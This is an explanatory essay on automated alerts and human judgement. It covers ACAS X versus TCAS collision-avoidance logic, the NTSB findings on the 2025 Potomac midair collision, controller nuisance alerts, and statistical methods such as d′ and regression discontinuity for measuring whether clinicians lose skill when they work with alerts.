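Sensors are imperfect, so the software has no exact situation to look up. TCAS works from a single best estimate. ACAS X uses a set of possible positions and speeds, weights each by its probability, and averages the costs over all of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft is somewhere harmless and a 20% chance that it is somewhere dangerous. Giving no alert has an expected cost of 0.5 in the first case and 8 in the second, for an average of 2.0. If an alert costs 1.2 in either case, the system alerts the crew. A system that used only the most likely position would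 compare 1.2 with 0.5 and give no alert.

ACAS X has no single time limit for alerts. If two level aircraft approach head-on, 500 feet apart in altitude, TCAS always alerts about 26 seconds before they pass, while ACAS X doesn't alert at all. If they are at almost the same altitude, it can be better to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. When a collision is too close for any manoeuvre to prevent, an alert carries a penalty but has no benefit, so the table recommends none.

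ACAS X is still a fixed rule, in that the same sensor data always produce the same advisory. Its cut-off applies to expected cost, which reflects more of the encounter than tau does.

### How experts set the costs

Nobody can look up how many needless alerts are as bad as one collision, or how much worse a reversal is than an ordinary advisory. Holland and colleagues describe how a team of experts settled these costs over fifteen months. In each of nine rounds, the team set the costs, had the computer produce a table, and compared it with TCAS in simulations. They then listed and ranked the behaviour they disliked and changed the costs.

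The first version was safer than TCAS but would have been intolerable to fly with. In one encounter it reversed the direction of its advisories ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The experts raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite. To favour milder advisories, they also added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds.

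| Compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 68% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |

The experts also reviewed by hand hundreds of the more than 100,000 encounters recorded around American airports. They accepted a reversal, for example, only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a new danger. Otherwise, they reasoned, the first advisory should have been different.

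The first version was the best possible solution for the costs it had, but people had to notice that those costs left out things pilots care about. ACAS X therefore relies heavily on expert judgement, but the experts make those judgements months or years before the flight, with time to compare cases and change their minds. A pilot with 25 seconds has no time to do either, although she may have information about the encounter that isn't in any table.

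### Fewer near collisions and fewer alerts

The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near collision means the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In millions of simulated encounters, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, about 36 would happen with TCAS, including about 16 caused by TCAS itself, and about 15 would happen with ACAS X, including about 8 caused by ACAS X.

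ACAS X also gave fewer alerts, but the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 59% and the main text gives it as 50%. The 59% figure seems more likely to be right, because the separate reductions for major airlines, regional airlines and business jets range from 52% to 64%.

Most of the alerts that disappeared were mild. Disruptive climbs and descents fell by only 28%, so they make up a larger share of the remaining alerts, about 1.4 to 1.8 times their share under TCAS. Pilots would get fewer alerts from ACAS X, but each alert would be more likely to require a disruptive climb or descent.

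Shortening the time limits in TCAS would reduce alerts but allow more near collisions. Reducing both requires better distinguishing dangerous encounters from safe ones. Two encounters with the same tau can be very different, and ACAS X uses some of the information that separates them, so it could plausibly reduce both.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the results come from simulations of an early version, run by the laboratory developing the system, with a standard model of how pilots respond. The recordings used for the alert counts come from a programme that monitors TCAS resolution advisories, so they probably leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted. That would make its alert rate look lower than it is.

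In a later master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) compared TCAS with ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. She was not part of the development team, and used a simulator built by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and two partners. She varied the altitudes, courses and speeds of two aircraft, and ran each encounter 10,000 times with random sensor errors and pilot responses. Near collisions were generally less likely with ACAS Xa than with TCAS, and the vertical gap between the aircraft was generally larger. The angle between the two courses significantly affected the risk with TCAS but had little or no effect with ACAS Xa.

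However, ACAS Xa was generally more sensitive to how pilots respond. Doubling the average delay before a pilot acted roughly doubled the probability of a near collision, and errors in measured altitude had a similar effect. ACAS Xa may still be safer than TCAS when pilots are slow, because if its risk ratio doubled from 1.48% to 2.96%, it would remain below the 3.60% for TCAS. But van Beek chose the encounters herself and did not weight them by how often they happen, so we can't use her results to calculate an overall risk ratio and compare it with the earlier one.

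### Approval and use

ACAS X has since moved from simulation to flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests of ACAS Xa. A nine-month evaluation on flights across the United States then showed that the traffic advisories and tracking software needed further changes.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) predicted that standards would appear in 2018 and that more than 30,000 airliners and cargo aircraft would eventually carry the system. International approval came later, when *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, introduced provisions for ACAS X that became applicable in November 2022. EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts either ACAS Xa or the latest TCAS as meeting its requirements. In the United States, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne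 Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives operators guidance on both.

The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL still described ACAS Xa as "forthcoming" in its *ACAS Guide* (2021). By the next edition, *ACAS Guide* (2025), it was one of only two systems that met the European mandate. Airlines may not have replaced their equipment, though, and public figures on how many aircraft carry ACAS Xa in 2026 are hard to find. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in service long after ACAS X arrives, so the two systems must be able to coordinate their advisories.

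### Checking the logic and predicting the alerts

An engineer can read a TCAS rule and ask whether it makes sense, but the ACAS Xa table lists millions of numbers without explanation, and van Beek calls its logic a black box. Kochenderfer and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2010 and expected that regulators would have to gain confidence in the method that produces the table, as well as test the finished product. An engineer could check any single entry, but a sequence of advisories may be dangerous even when each one looks reasonable, as the ten reversals in 21 seconds showed.

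This objection assumes that people understand the rules in TCAS, which is only partly true. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe some of those rules as ones "whose justification has been lost". Kuchar's detailed study of individual encounters helped show how modified tau affects TCAS, but it was not enough to suggest a reliable repair to the formula. Engineers can also check ACAS X with adaptive stress testing, in which software searches for the most likely ways the system could fail. Mathematical proofs can go further and cover every possible outcome, but they hold only under the model's assumptions, including those about pilots.

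Pilots may also find ACAS X harder to predict. A crew at 8,000 feet can expect a resolution advisory from TCAS about 25 seconds before closest approach, but ACAS X might issue one later or not at all, depending on vertical speeds that the crew may not be able to judge. The developers tried to make the advisories acceptable by reducing reversals and altitude crossings, and they used a flight simulator to check the timing. But a pilot can find an advisory reasonable afterwards without having been able to predict it.

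Predictability matters less when the predictable alert is usually unnecessary, as it is for two aircraft correctly passing 500 feet apart, and more if surprise makes pilots hesitate. In the head-on encounters that Holland and colleagues plotted, the first ACAS X advisory came later than the one from TCAS, which leaves less time to make up for a slow response. That may partly explain why ACAS Xa was more sensitive to pilot delay in van Beek's simulations. At 1,500 feet per minute, each second of hesitation reduces separation by 25 feet, so four seconds remove the 100 feet that defines a near collision.

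## Pilots and controllers facing alerts: the 2025 Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no order to climb because the jet was too low. The air traffic controller also received a conflict alert and within seconds asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. They said they could, but they were probably looking at a different aircraft.

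The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings a year later in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The report reconstructs what each alert showed and when, and uses simulations to estimate what other equipment would have done.

### The last two minutes

The jet was approaching from the south to land on runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead. They had to turn right, off the straight approach, and then left across the river. The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, a published helicopter route with a ceiling of 200 feet there. Its pilot was taking an annual test with night-vision goggles, and an instructor handled the radio. One controller was responsible for both aircraft but spoke to them on separate frequencies, so neither crew could hear the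 other's replies.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about a jet circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" does not reach them. The instructor reports the jet in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| 26 | The conflict alert starts in the tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
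| 19 | TCAS calls "Traffic, traffic" in the jet. |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. One of them presses the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocks most of the message. |
| 15 | The instructor again reports the jet in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. |
| 6 | The instructor tells the pilot to move left. |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull up sharply. |

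Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep these two aircraft at least one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

When the instructor first reported the jet in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aircraft approaching from the south. Through the goggles, they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. He answered almost immediately, and the NTSB concludes that he never positively identified the jet. He probably expected it to land on runway 1, because only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year. That expectation was normally useful, since it was right about 19 times in 20. The controller's message should have corrected it, but the crew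 did not receive the word that showed this jet was an exception.

### Why TCAS gave no order

When TCAS called out the traffic, the aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots, which gives a time to collision (tau) of 18 seconds. But TCAS also has altitude limits, which override tau. It gives no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet above the ground or climbing below 1,100 feet. The jet was at 448 feet, so its crew could get only a traffic advisory. Below 400 feet on descent, TCAS does not announce traffic advisories aloud, although a yellow warning still appears on the display. The jet descended through 400 feet about six seconds after the call.

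Engineers set the altitude limits to prevent nuisance alerts. At the time, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. A pilot who followed an unnecessary advisory to climb would have to abandon the landing. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so software could now filter out many of these alerts, but the NTSB notes that nobody adjusted the limits.

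At higher altitudes, a traffic advisory with no resolution advisory after it suggests that the danger is moderate. Pilots cannot infer this below 900 feet, because TCAS withholds resolution advisories there however dangerous the encounter is. A pilot who does not know about the limit may therefore be falsely reassured. When investigators asked five pilots from the jet's airline about the limit, only one gave the correct altitude. Nobody can tell whether the pilots of the jet knew it. The display shows "TA ONLY" when resolution advisories are off, but the crew were turning towards the runway at the time and had little attention to spare for it.

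After any traffic advisory, crews are supposed to look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, and the voice alert did not indicate where to look. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft as a threat, decide what to do and move out of the way. By that estimate, the jet's crew had about 6.5 seconds to find a helicopter that was flying low at night against city lights and barely appeared to move across their view.

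Two crews from the airline flew the same approach in a simulator and were told to spend five seconds looking for traffic after the advisory. One captain looked ahead and saw only the river. The other began looking, found himself too high, and abandoned the landing. He and his first officer rated their workload at 7 out of 10, which the scale defines as intolerable. Both captains knew the advisory was coming and flew without the gusts that the accident crew faced, so the task was probably harder for that crew. The accident flight's cockpit recording contains no discussion of the advisory.

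### What other equipment would have done

Most aircraft in busy American airspace must use a system called ADS-B Out to broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second. The equipment that receives these broadcasts, ADS-B In, is optional. The helicopter was not broadcasting because its transponder had the wrong settings, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to a jet with ADS-B In.

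The NTSB simulated the warnings that different equipment would have given. The last column subtracts the 12.5 seconds a pilot needs to react.

| Equipment | First warning before impact | Time left to find the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, as fitted to the jet | 19 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| ACAS Xa in the jet | About 27 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| ADS-B In with spoken alerts in the jet | 59 seconds | 46.5 seconds |
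| Tablet with ADS-B In in the helicopter | 48 seconds | 35.5 seconds |

The ADS-B In system would also have told the jet's pilots where to look. Its first alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", and a second would have come 35 seconds before impact. The NTSB cites field trials in which traffic alerts made a pilot's search eight times as effective.

The helicopter crew had tablets that could show ADS-B traffic, but the tablets probably did not help them. Their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and other pilots in the battalion told investigators that flying low on these routes was too demanding for them to watch a screen. The traffic app also stops its spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only 9 feet above that when the alert was due.

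MIT Lincoln Laboratory also simulated the encounter for the NTSB with resolution advisories allowed at lower altitudes. It ran each condition at least 100 times with different errors in the aircraft's measured positions. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but obeyed resolution advisories after five seconds.

| System in the jet | Lowest altitude for a resolution advisory | Risk of a near collision, compared with the jet's TCAS |
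|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Present limit | 100% |
| TCAS | 300 feet | Less than 35% |
| ACAS Xa | 300 feet | Less than 10% |

ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS, so it could not have given a resolution advisory either. Its cost-based logic would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but the crew would still have had to find the helicopter themselves. In simulations, most of the reduction in risk came from lowering the altitude limit, and the better logic reduced the remaining risk. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, would have more than halved the risk without changing the jet's equipment. It is still in development, and its draft design gives no alerts below 200 feet, so it could not help in some of the simulated runs.

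These results are a good reason to reconsider the limits, but they do not show that lower ones would be better overall. The laboratory simulated only one encounter, already known to have ended in a collision. To choose a new limit, the FAA would also need to know how many safe landings a 300-foot limit would interrupt and the risks of a sudden climb so close to the ground. The reductions also depend on pilots responding promptly, since ACAS Xa was sensitive to delayed responses in van Beek's simulations.

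The jet could not have carried ACAS Xa, because nobody made the hardware for that model. The NTSB reports that no airline had ACAS Xa in operation when the agency published its findings in January 2026, eight years after the technical standards were completed. European regulators did not accept those standards until March 2025, and American rules still do not require airlines to replace TCAS.

### The alert in the tower

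The controller's alert came seven seconds before the one in the jet. A tone sounded and "CA" flashed beside both aircraft on his radar screen. Three calculations can trigger this alert, some based on where the aircraft are heading and others on how close they already are. The alert is the same whichever calculation triggers it, so the controller has to judge how serious the conflict is from the rest of the screen.

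Controllers at the airport described these alerts as common. In the half hour before the collision, the tone was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, although some of these picked up the same continuing alert. Controllers told investigators that the alert often sounded for aircraft that were already moving apart, or kept sounding after they had dealt with the conflict. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied 315 similar alerts in West Africa. They count an alert as a nuisance if it continues after the controller has acted, because the software is following its rule but does not account for the controller's solution.

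The main American figures come from Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, which covered 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts. In 67% of the cases where they did act, they acted before the alert. The NTSB gives an estimate from this research that 81% to 87% of alerts are nuisances. The 44% with no response and two-thirds of the remaining 56% add up to about 81%, so the lower estimate seems to count correct alerts as nuisances when the controller had already noticed the conflict.

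The Washington controller was talking to another helicopter when the alert began, and he responded about six seconds later by calling the accident helicopter. He asked a question, but FAA rules required him to issue a safety alert if he judged the aircraft to be unsafely close. A safety alert warns the crew of the conflict and, if possible, suggests an immediate turn, climb or descent. The NTSB found that neither crew received one, and that such a warning could have led them to avoid the collision.

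The instructor's reply may have reassured the controller, but it was weaker evidence than it appeared. Suppose 15% of conflict alerts need action, and a crew in real danger is only a tenth as likely to report the traffic in sight as a crew that is safely clear. After such a report, the chance that the controller needs to act falls to about 2%. If crews report traffic in sight out of habit, whether or not they are in danger, the chance stays at 15%. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen the traffic if he knew it was far away. The NTSB believes that this habit had spread because visual separation kept traffic moving, and that controllers could overestimate what crews had seen.

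More informative alerts might have helped the controller. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of a conflict, which would turn a yes-or-no alarm into a graded one. The radar system had already calculated where the aircraft were going and how close they were, but its alert did not distinguish a brief convergence from an imminent collision. The Berlin experiments suggest that extra alert levels help mainly when a busy person can use them to decide what to check, which seems to apply to a controller handling two sets of traffic.

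### Whether false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones

The NTSB warns that frequent nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, but the best field test of this idea did not support it. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records of 497 alerts to measure whether and how quickly controllers handling flights between airports changed an aircraft's path. On average 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more cases of aircraft coming closer than the rules allow.

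Controllers often acted before the alert, which probably explains much of this result. They were watching the same aircraft on radar, so they could notice a conflict without trusting the alert. In the laboratory, by contrast, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less with alerts as false ones became more common.

The field study is reassuring but not conclusive. Wickens and colleagues compared averages from only five facilities, and with so few, even a strong correlation is hard to distinguish from chance unless it reaches about 0.88. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts might also have differed in experience or workload. The results may not apply to a tower, where aircraft routinely fly much closer together and a controller may have 26 seconds to act. The Washington controller had not anticipated this conflict early enough to resolve it, so he depended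 on the alert more than the controllers in the study usually did.

The Potomac collision cannot settle the matter either. The controller's quick call suggests that he noticed the alert, but he might have given a firmer warning if fewer of the earlier alerts had been needless. Or he might have asked the same question anyway, because he had already approved visual separation after the instructor first reported the jet in sight.

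### When a crew follows the controller

The jet's crew had no TCAS order to follow, but both crews had one in an earlier collision, over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew got a TCAS order to climb, and the cargo crew got one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

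The controller's instruction would have been reasonable if the cargo plane had stayed level. But the two TCAS units had coordinated their orders, and each order was safe only if the other crew did not do the opposite of what its own unit ordered. Neither crew could have worked this out from its own situation, however good its judgement. This is a much stronger reason to obey a resolution advisory than the system's general accuracy. It does not apply to sepsis alerts, because a nurse who dismisses one does not make another nurse's correct response dangerous.

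The airline that operated the Potomac jet tells its pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight. This rule cannot help below the altitude limit, where pilots receive no resolution advisories. They then depend on the controller and on what they can see, and neither prevented the collision over the Potomac.

### Other causes and the response

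The NTSB lists the limitations of both aircraft's alerting systems, including altitude limits on alerts, as a contributing factor in the Potomac collision rather than the main cause. Its probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and its failure to review the route or act on warnings about it. The NTSB also blames the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the workload of a controller covering two positions.

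The route's 200-foot ceiling was another fixed limit, and it did not allow for errors in measuring altitude. The permitted errors in an airworthy altimeter can total more than 100 feet, and Army standards allow pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude. A pilot aiming for 200 feet could therefore be at 400 feet and still within both tolerances. The accident crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so they thought they were below the ceiling when they collided with the jet at 278 feet. On that part of the route, 260 of 523 recorded flights had gone above the ceiling at some point. The Army had not made sure its pilots understood these altimeter errors.

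The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the accident. In March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 near runway 33 from its charts, and it stopped the use of that runway during certain helicopter operations. These changes don't depend on anyone responding correctly to an alert.

The NTSB made 50 further recommendations in January 2026. It called for better conflict alerts in towers, ADS-B In with audible warnings on all aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, and ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to study lower altitude limits for ACAS X and, if they prove safe, to require airlines to adopt them.

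Congress has considered several responses to the collision. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025 that would require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by ALPA, the main American pilots' union. A provision in the 2026 defence bill would have let military helicopters train around Washington if they gave warnings compatible with airliners' TCAS. AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision* reports that the head of the NTSB objected, partly because TCAS suppresses alerts during low descents.

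Another bill, the ALERT Act, deals with the altitude limits directly. The version the NTSB reviewed would require the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible. A committee would have to consider the results when it recommends new rules. The NTSB says this falls short of its recommendation.

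## How a loss of human discrimination can be measured

To find out whether working with an alert has made people worse at spotting danger, researchers need to test them on many cases without it, both before and after they have worked with it. They also need a measure that separates lost skill from caution. One collision can't show whether years of conflict alerts had made the Washington controller worse at spotting danger.

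### Why accuracy and hit rate are not enough

Suppose a nurse judges a set of patients without any alert. She catches 80% of the ill ones and has a false-alarm rate of 20%. Two years after her hospital introduces a sepsis alert, she takes a similar test, again without the alert. The table compares two possible results with her original one. Its last column is c, a measure of her criterion, which Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, define as

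c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

When c is zero, the clinician's criterion lies midway between the average well patient and the average ill one. A higher c means she requires more evidence before judging a patient ill.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if half are ill | Accuracy if 2% are ill | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
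| After, more cautious | 70% | 12% | 79% | 88% | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| After, less skilled | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

She catches 70% of the ill patients in both later results, so her hit rate alone cannot show whether her skill has changed. If her false-alarm rate fell to 12%, she has only become more cautious, and her d′ is practically unchanged. If it rose to 30%, her criterion is the same, but she has become much worse at telling ill patients from well ones.

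Accuracy is no better as a measure of discrimination, because it depends on the proportion of patients who are ill. Greater caution lowers her accuracy by one percentage point when half of them are ill but raises it by eight when only 2% are. Her accuracy could even rise while her discrimination fell. If she caught 50% of ill patients with a false-alarm rate of 10%, her accuracy on the second ward, where 2% are ill, would be 89%, but her d′ would be only 1.28.

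A d′ calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can also mislead if ill patients vary more than well ones. Suppose the curve for ill patients is one and a half times as wide as the curve for well patients, and their averages are two well-patient standard deviations apart. A doctor's d′ would then be 1.6 at a false-alarm rate of 20% and 1.8 at a rate of 7%. She would seem more skilled just because she had become more cautious about calling patients ill, and this could hide a real loss of discrimination.

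The six-step certainty ratings that O'Brien and Feldman describe avoid this problem. The researcher calculates the nurse's hit rate and false-alarm rate counting only a rating of 6 (certainly ill) as "ill", then 5 or more, and so on down to 2 or more. Suppose the nurse gives a rating of at least 4 to 80% of ill patients and 20% of well ones, and at least 5 to 66% of ill patients and 10% of well ones. These pairs are two points on her ROC curve, and both give a d′ of about 1.7. If d′ differs from point to point, the researcher should compare her whole ROC curve, or its AUC, before and after.

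### Testing before, during and after

A good study tests people three times: without alerts before they start using them, with alerts, and without alerts after months or years of use. It also needs a comparison group of similar people who take the same tests but never work with alerts. For example, suppose d′ without alerts falls from 1.68 to 1.40 among nurses who worked with alerts, and from 1.68 to 1.60 among nurses who did not. The loss attributable to the alerts is then 0.28 − 0.08, or 0.20.

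The test with alerts shows how well nurses use them, but it can't reveal lost skill. A nurse who copies a system with a d′ of 2.1 will score 2.1 however little of her own skill is left. O'Brien and Feldman noticed this problem in an earlier experiment, where people could read gauges and also got more accurate advice. When their decisions improved, nobody could tell whether they had combined the two sources or just followed the advice. O'Brien and Feldman therefore varied the advice from very poor (a d′ of 0.19) to very good (2.77), while the four gauges together allowed a d′ of about 1.3. People's performance rose with the quality of the advice, so they couldn't have been using the gauges alone. But even with this design, it was hard to distinguish people who combined the sources from people who used whichever was better.

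Without a comparison group, a researcher might blame the alerts for a decline in discrimination that was caused by harder test cases or a change in staffing. Before-and-after studies of patients have the same weakness. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* describes a hospital system that seemed to lower mortality when researchers compared the periods before and after its introduction. When they added a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the system had no effect.

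Comparing people who happen to rely on alerts with people who don't can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a study in which adjusted mortality was 18.7% lower among patients when staff confirmed their sepsis alerts within three hours. Staff may have responded faster when a patient was more obviously ill or the shift was better staffed, so the alert may not explain the difference. Random assignment avoids this problem, ideally by whole ward so that nurses with alerts don't influence those without.

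The comparison group also keeps practising without help, which matters most for trainees. If trainees without alerts improve from 1.2 to 1.7 while those with alerts stay at 1.2, the trainees with alerts have failed to gain skill rather than lost it. A hospital would want to know about either problem, but it needs scores from before the alerts were introduced to distinguish them.

In a crossover design, half of the nurses work with alerts and then without them, and the other half do the reverse. Each nurse is compared with herself, so differences between nurses matter much less. This works well for measuring how much an alert helps while it is on, but badly for measuring a lasting loss of skill, because the nurses who had alerts first would carry the loss into their period without them. A researcher can look for this by comparing the two groups' performance without alerts, but that means comparing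 different people again, which gives up the main advantage of the crossover.

### Test cases and silent running

Dangerous cases are too rare for researchers to measure discrimination from ordinary work alone. At 0.02 deteriorations per patient per day, a nurse with five patients would need about 1,000 working days to see 100 of them. Researchers can instead add test cases with known answers to her work, or give her a separate test in which half the patients are ill. She may expect more illness in the separate test and lower her criterion, but that should not change her d′.

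The tests before and after should use different but equally difficult sets of cases, because nurses may remember the answers to cases they have already seen. If half the nurses start with set A and half with set B before switching, any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out on average.

Seeded cases have a more serious weakness when they consist only of records. A nurse can't see from a chart that a patient is grey and confused, and those signs may be the evidence she uses best. A test on charts therefore mostly measures the skills she shares with the software. Video or actors would test more of her skills but would cost more.

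Hospitals can also run an alert silently, so that the software scores real patients and logs its alerts but staff never see them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment. An English evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the software's results from radiologists so that the results could not influence anyone's reading. A silent run before launch records how the software and unaided staff each perform on the same patients. Returning to silent running later would give a second unaided period, but it would take away an alert that staff may have come to depend on. Methods for silent trials also vary a lot between hospitals, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent trials of AI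 in healthcare.

### How many cases a test needs

A measured d′ is only an estimate, because another sample of patients would give slightly different rates. Suero and colleagues give the usual approximation for its standard error:

standard error of d′ ≈ √[H(1 − H) ÷ (n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (n₀ × φ(z(F))²)].

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the nurse's first test, with 100 cases of each kind, the height is 0.28 at both points. Each term of the sum is 0.16 ÷ (100 × 0.28²), or about 0.020, so the standard error is √0.041, or 0.20. The exact calculations in Miller's *The sampling distribution of d'* (1996) agree well with this. For a true d′ of 1.5, they give a standard error of 0.25 with 64 cases of each kind and 0.18 with 128.

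An error of 0.20 means that the nurse's real d′ could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1. The error for the change between two such tests is about 0.29, so her measured d′ has to change by nearly 0.6 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Even a real loss as large as the one in the earlier table, from 1.68 to 1.05, would be detected only about 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 in one nurse, a researcher would need roughly 1,600 dangerous and 1,600 harmless cases in each test, which is impractical.

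Adding harmless cases doesn't help much. With 100 ill patients and 4,900 well ones, the error only falls from 0.20 to 0.14, because the uncertainty about the hit rate remains. Testing more people is more effective. With 50 nurses in each group, 100 cases of each kind per test, and real changes that vary between nurses with a standard deviation of 0.2, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.2. Ten people are probably too few for a finding of "no significant loss" to rule out much.

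Small tests can also distort d′. If a nurse catches all 20 ill patients, z of her hit rate is infinite and d′ has no value. Researchers commonly count 19.5 hits instead of 20, but this distorts the average d′. Miller simulated experiments in which everybody had a true d′ of 2.56, but half the people judged 20 cases of each kind and half judged 80. The people with fewer cases appeared significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. A study with a short test at the start and a long one at the end could therefore report a loss that never happened. Miller recommends at least 60 cases of each kind when d′ is below 2, and 100 to 200 when it is between 2 and 3.

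Researchers should also calculate d′ for each person before averaging. Suppose two nurses each have a d′ of 1.68. After working with alerts, one becomes much less ready to report a problem, with a hit rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the other becomes much more ready, with rates of 95% and 48%. Neither has lost any skill, but their average rates of about 73% and 27% give a d′ of only about 1.25. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows how the same averaging can make a group of decision makers look worse than an algorithm when the individuals are no worse.

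### Finding people who copy a cut-off

A nurse who uses her own evidence will review a larger share of patients at higher scores, but the share should rise gradually. If she copies the alert, it will jump at the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6, and she reviews 30% of patients with scores just below it and 75% of those just above. The two groups have nearly the same risk, so the alert is the likely reason for the jump of 45 percentage points. A nurse who only copied the alert would go from 0% to 100%.

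To measure the jump, a researcher fits one line to the cases just below the cut-off and another to those just above, then takes the gap between the lines at the cut-off:

jump = (rate approached from above) − (rate approached from below).

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The rate can be the share of patients whom staff review or the share who have a bad outcome.

A nurse who sees only the alert should lower her criterion when it appears, so even ideal use of the alert produces a jump in decisions. If she can also see the score, a large jump is harder to justify, because scores of 0.59 and 0.61 call for nearly the same response. A jump that remained after the hospital switched the alert off would be more worrying still. This could happen with a limit that staff can check themselves, such as a systolic blood pressure of 90.

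People can adopt cut-offs that no machine enforces. According to Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine* (2023), the economist Stephen Coussens examined more than five million patient records and found that doctors were almost 10% more likely to test patients just over 40 for a heart attack than patients just under 40. A few weeks of age hardly change the risk, but they change the age on the chart from 39 to 40.

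*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examined whether outcomes at Stanford Hospital changed abruptly at an alert threshold. Software scored patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and, at 65, alerted the nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist. Among 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold, the alert was associated with a 10.4 percentage point reduction in the combined rate of emergency team calls, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

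This effect is large but very uncertain. The interval included zero when Gallo and colleagues used patients more than nine points from the cut-off, and they found no clear effect on deaths. Staff also decide when to make calls and transfers, so some of the reduction could have come from the meeting replacing an emergency call rather than from patients doing better. The result reflects the combined effect of the alert, the meeting and the checklist, and doesn't show whether anyone's own judgement changed.

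### What the discontinuity method assumes

The method works only if patients just above and just below the cut-off are alike in everything but the alert. If the hospital also sends a senior doctor at the same score, the jump will include the doctor's effect. Gallo and colleagues found no jump at 65 in patients' ages or existing illnesses. They also found no significant jump in outcomes among patients whose scores the software had calculated silently (an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1).

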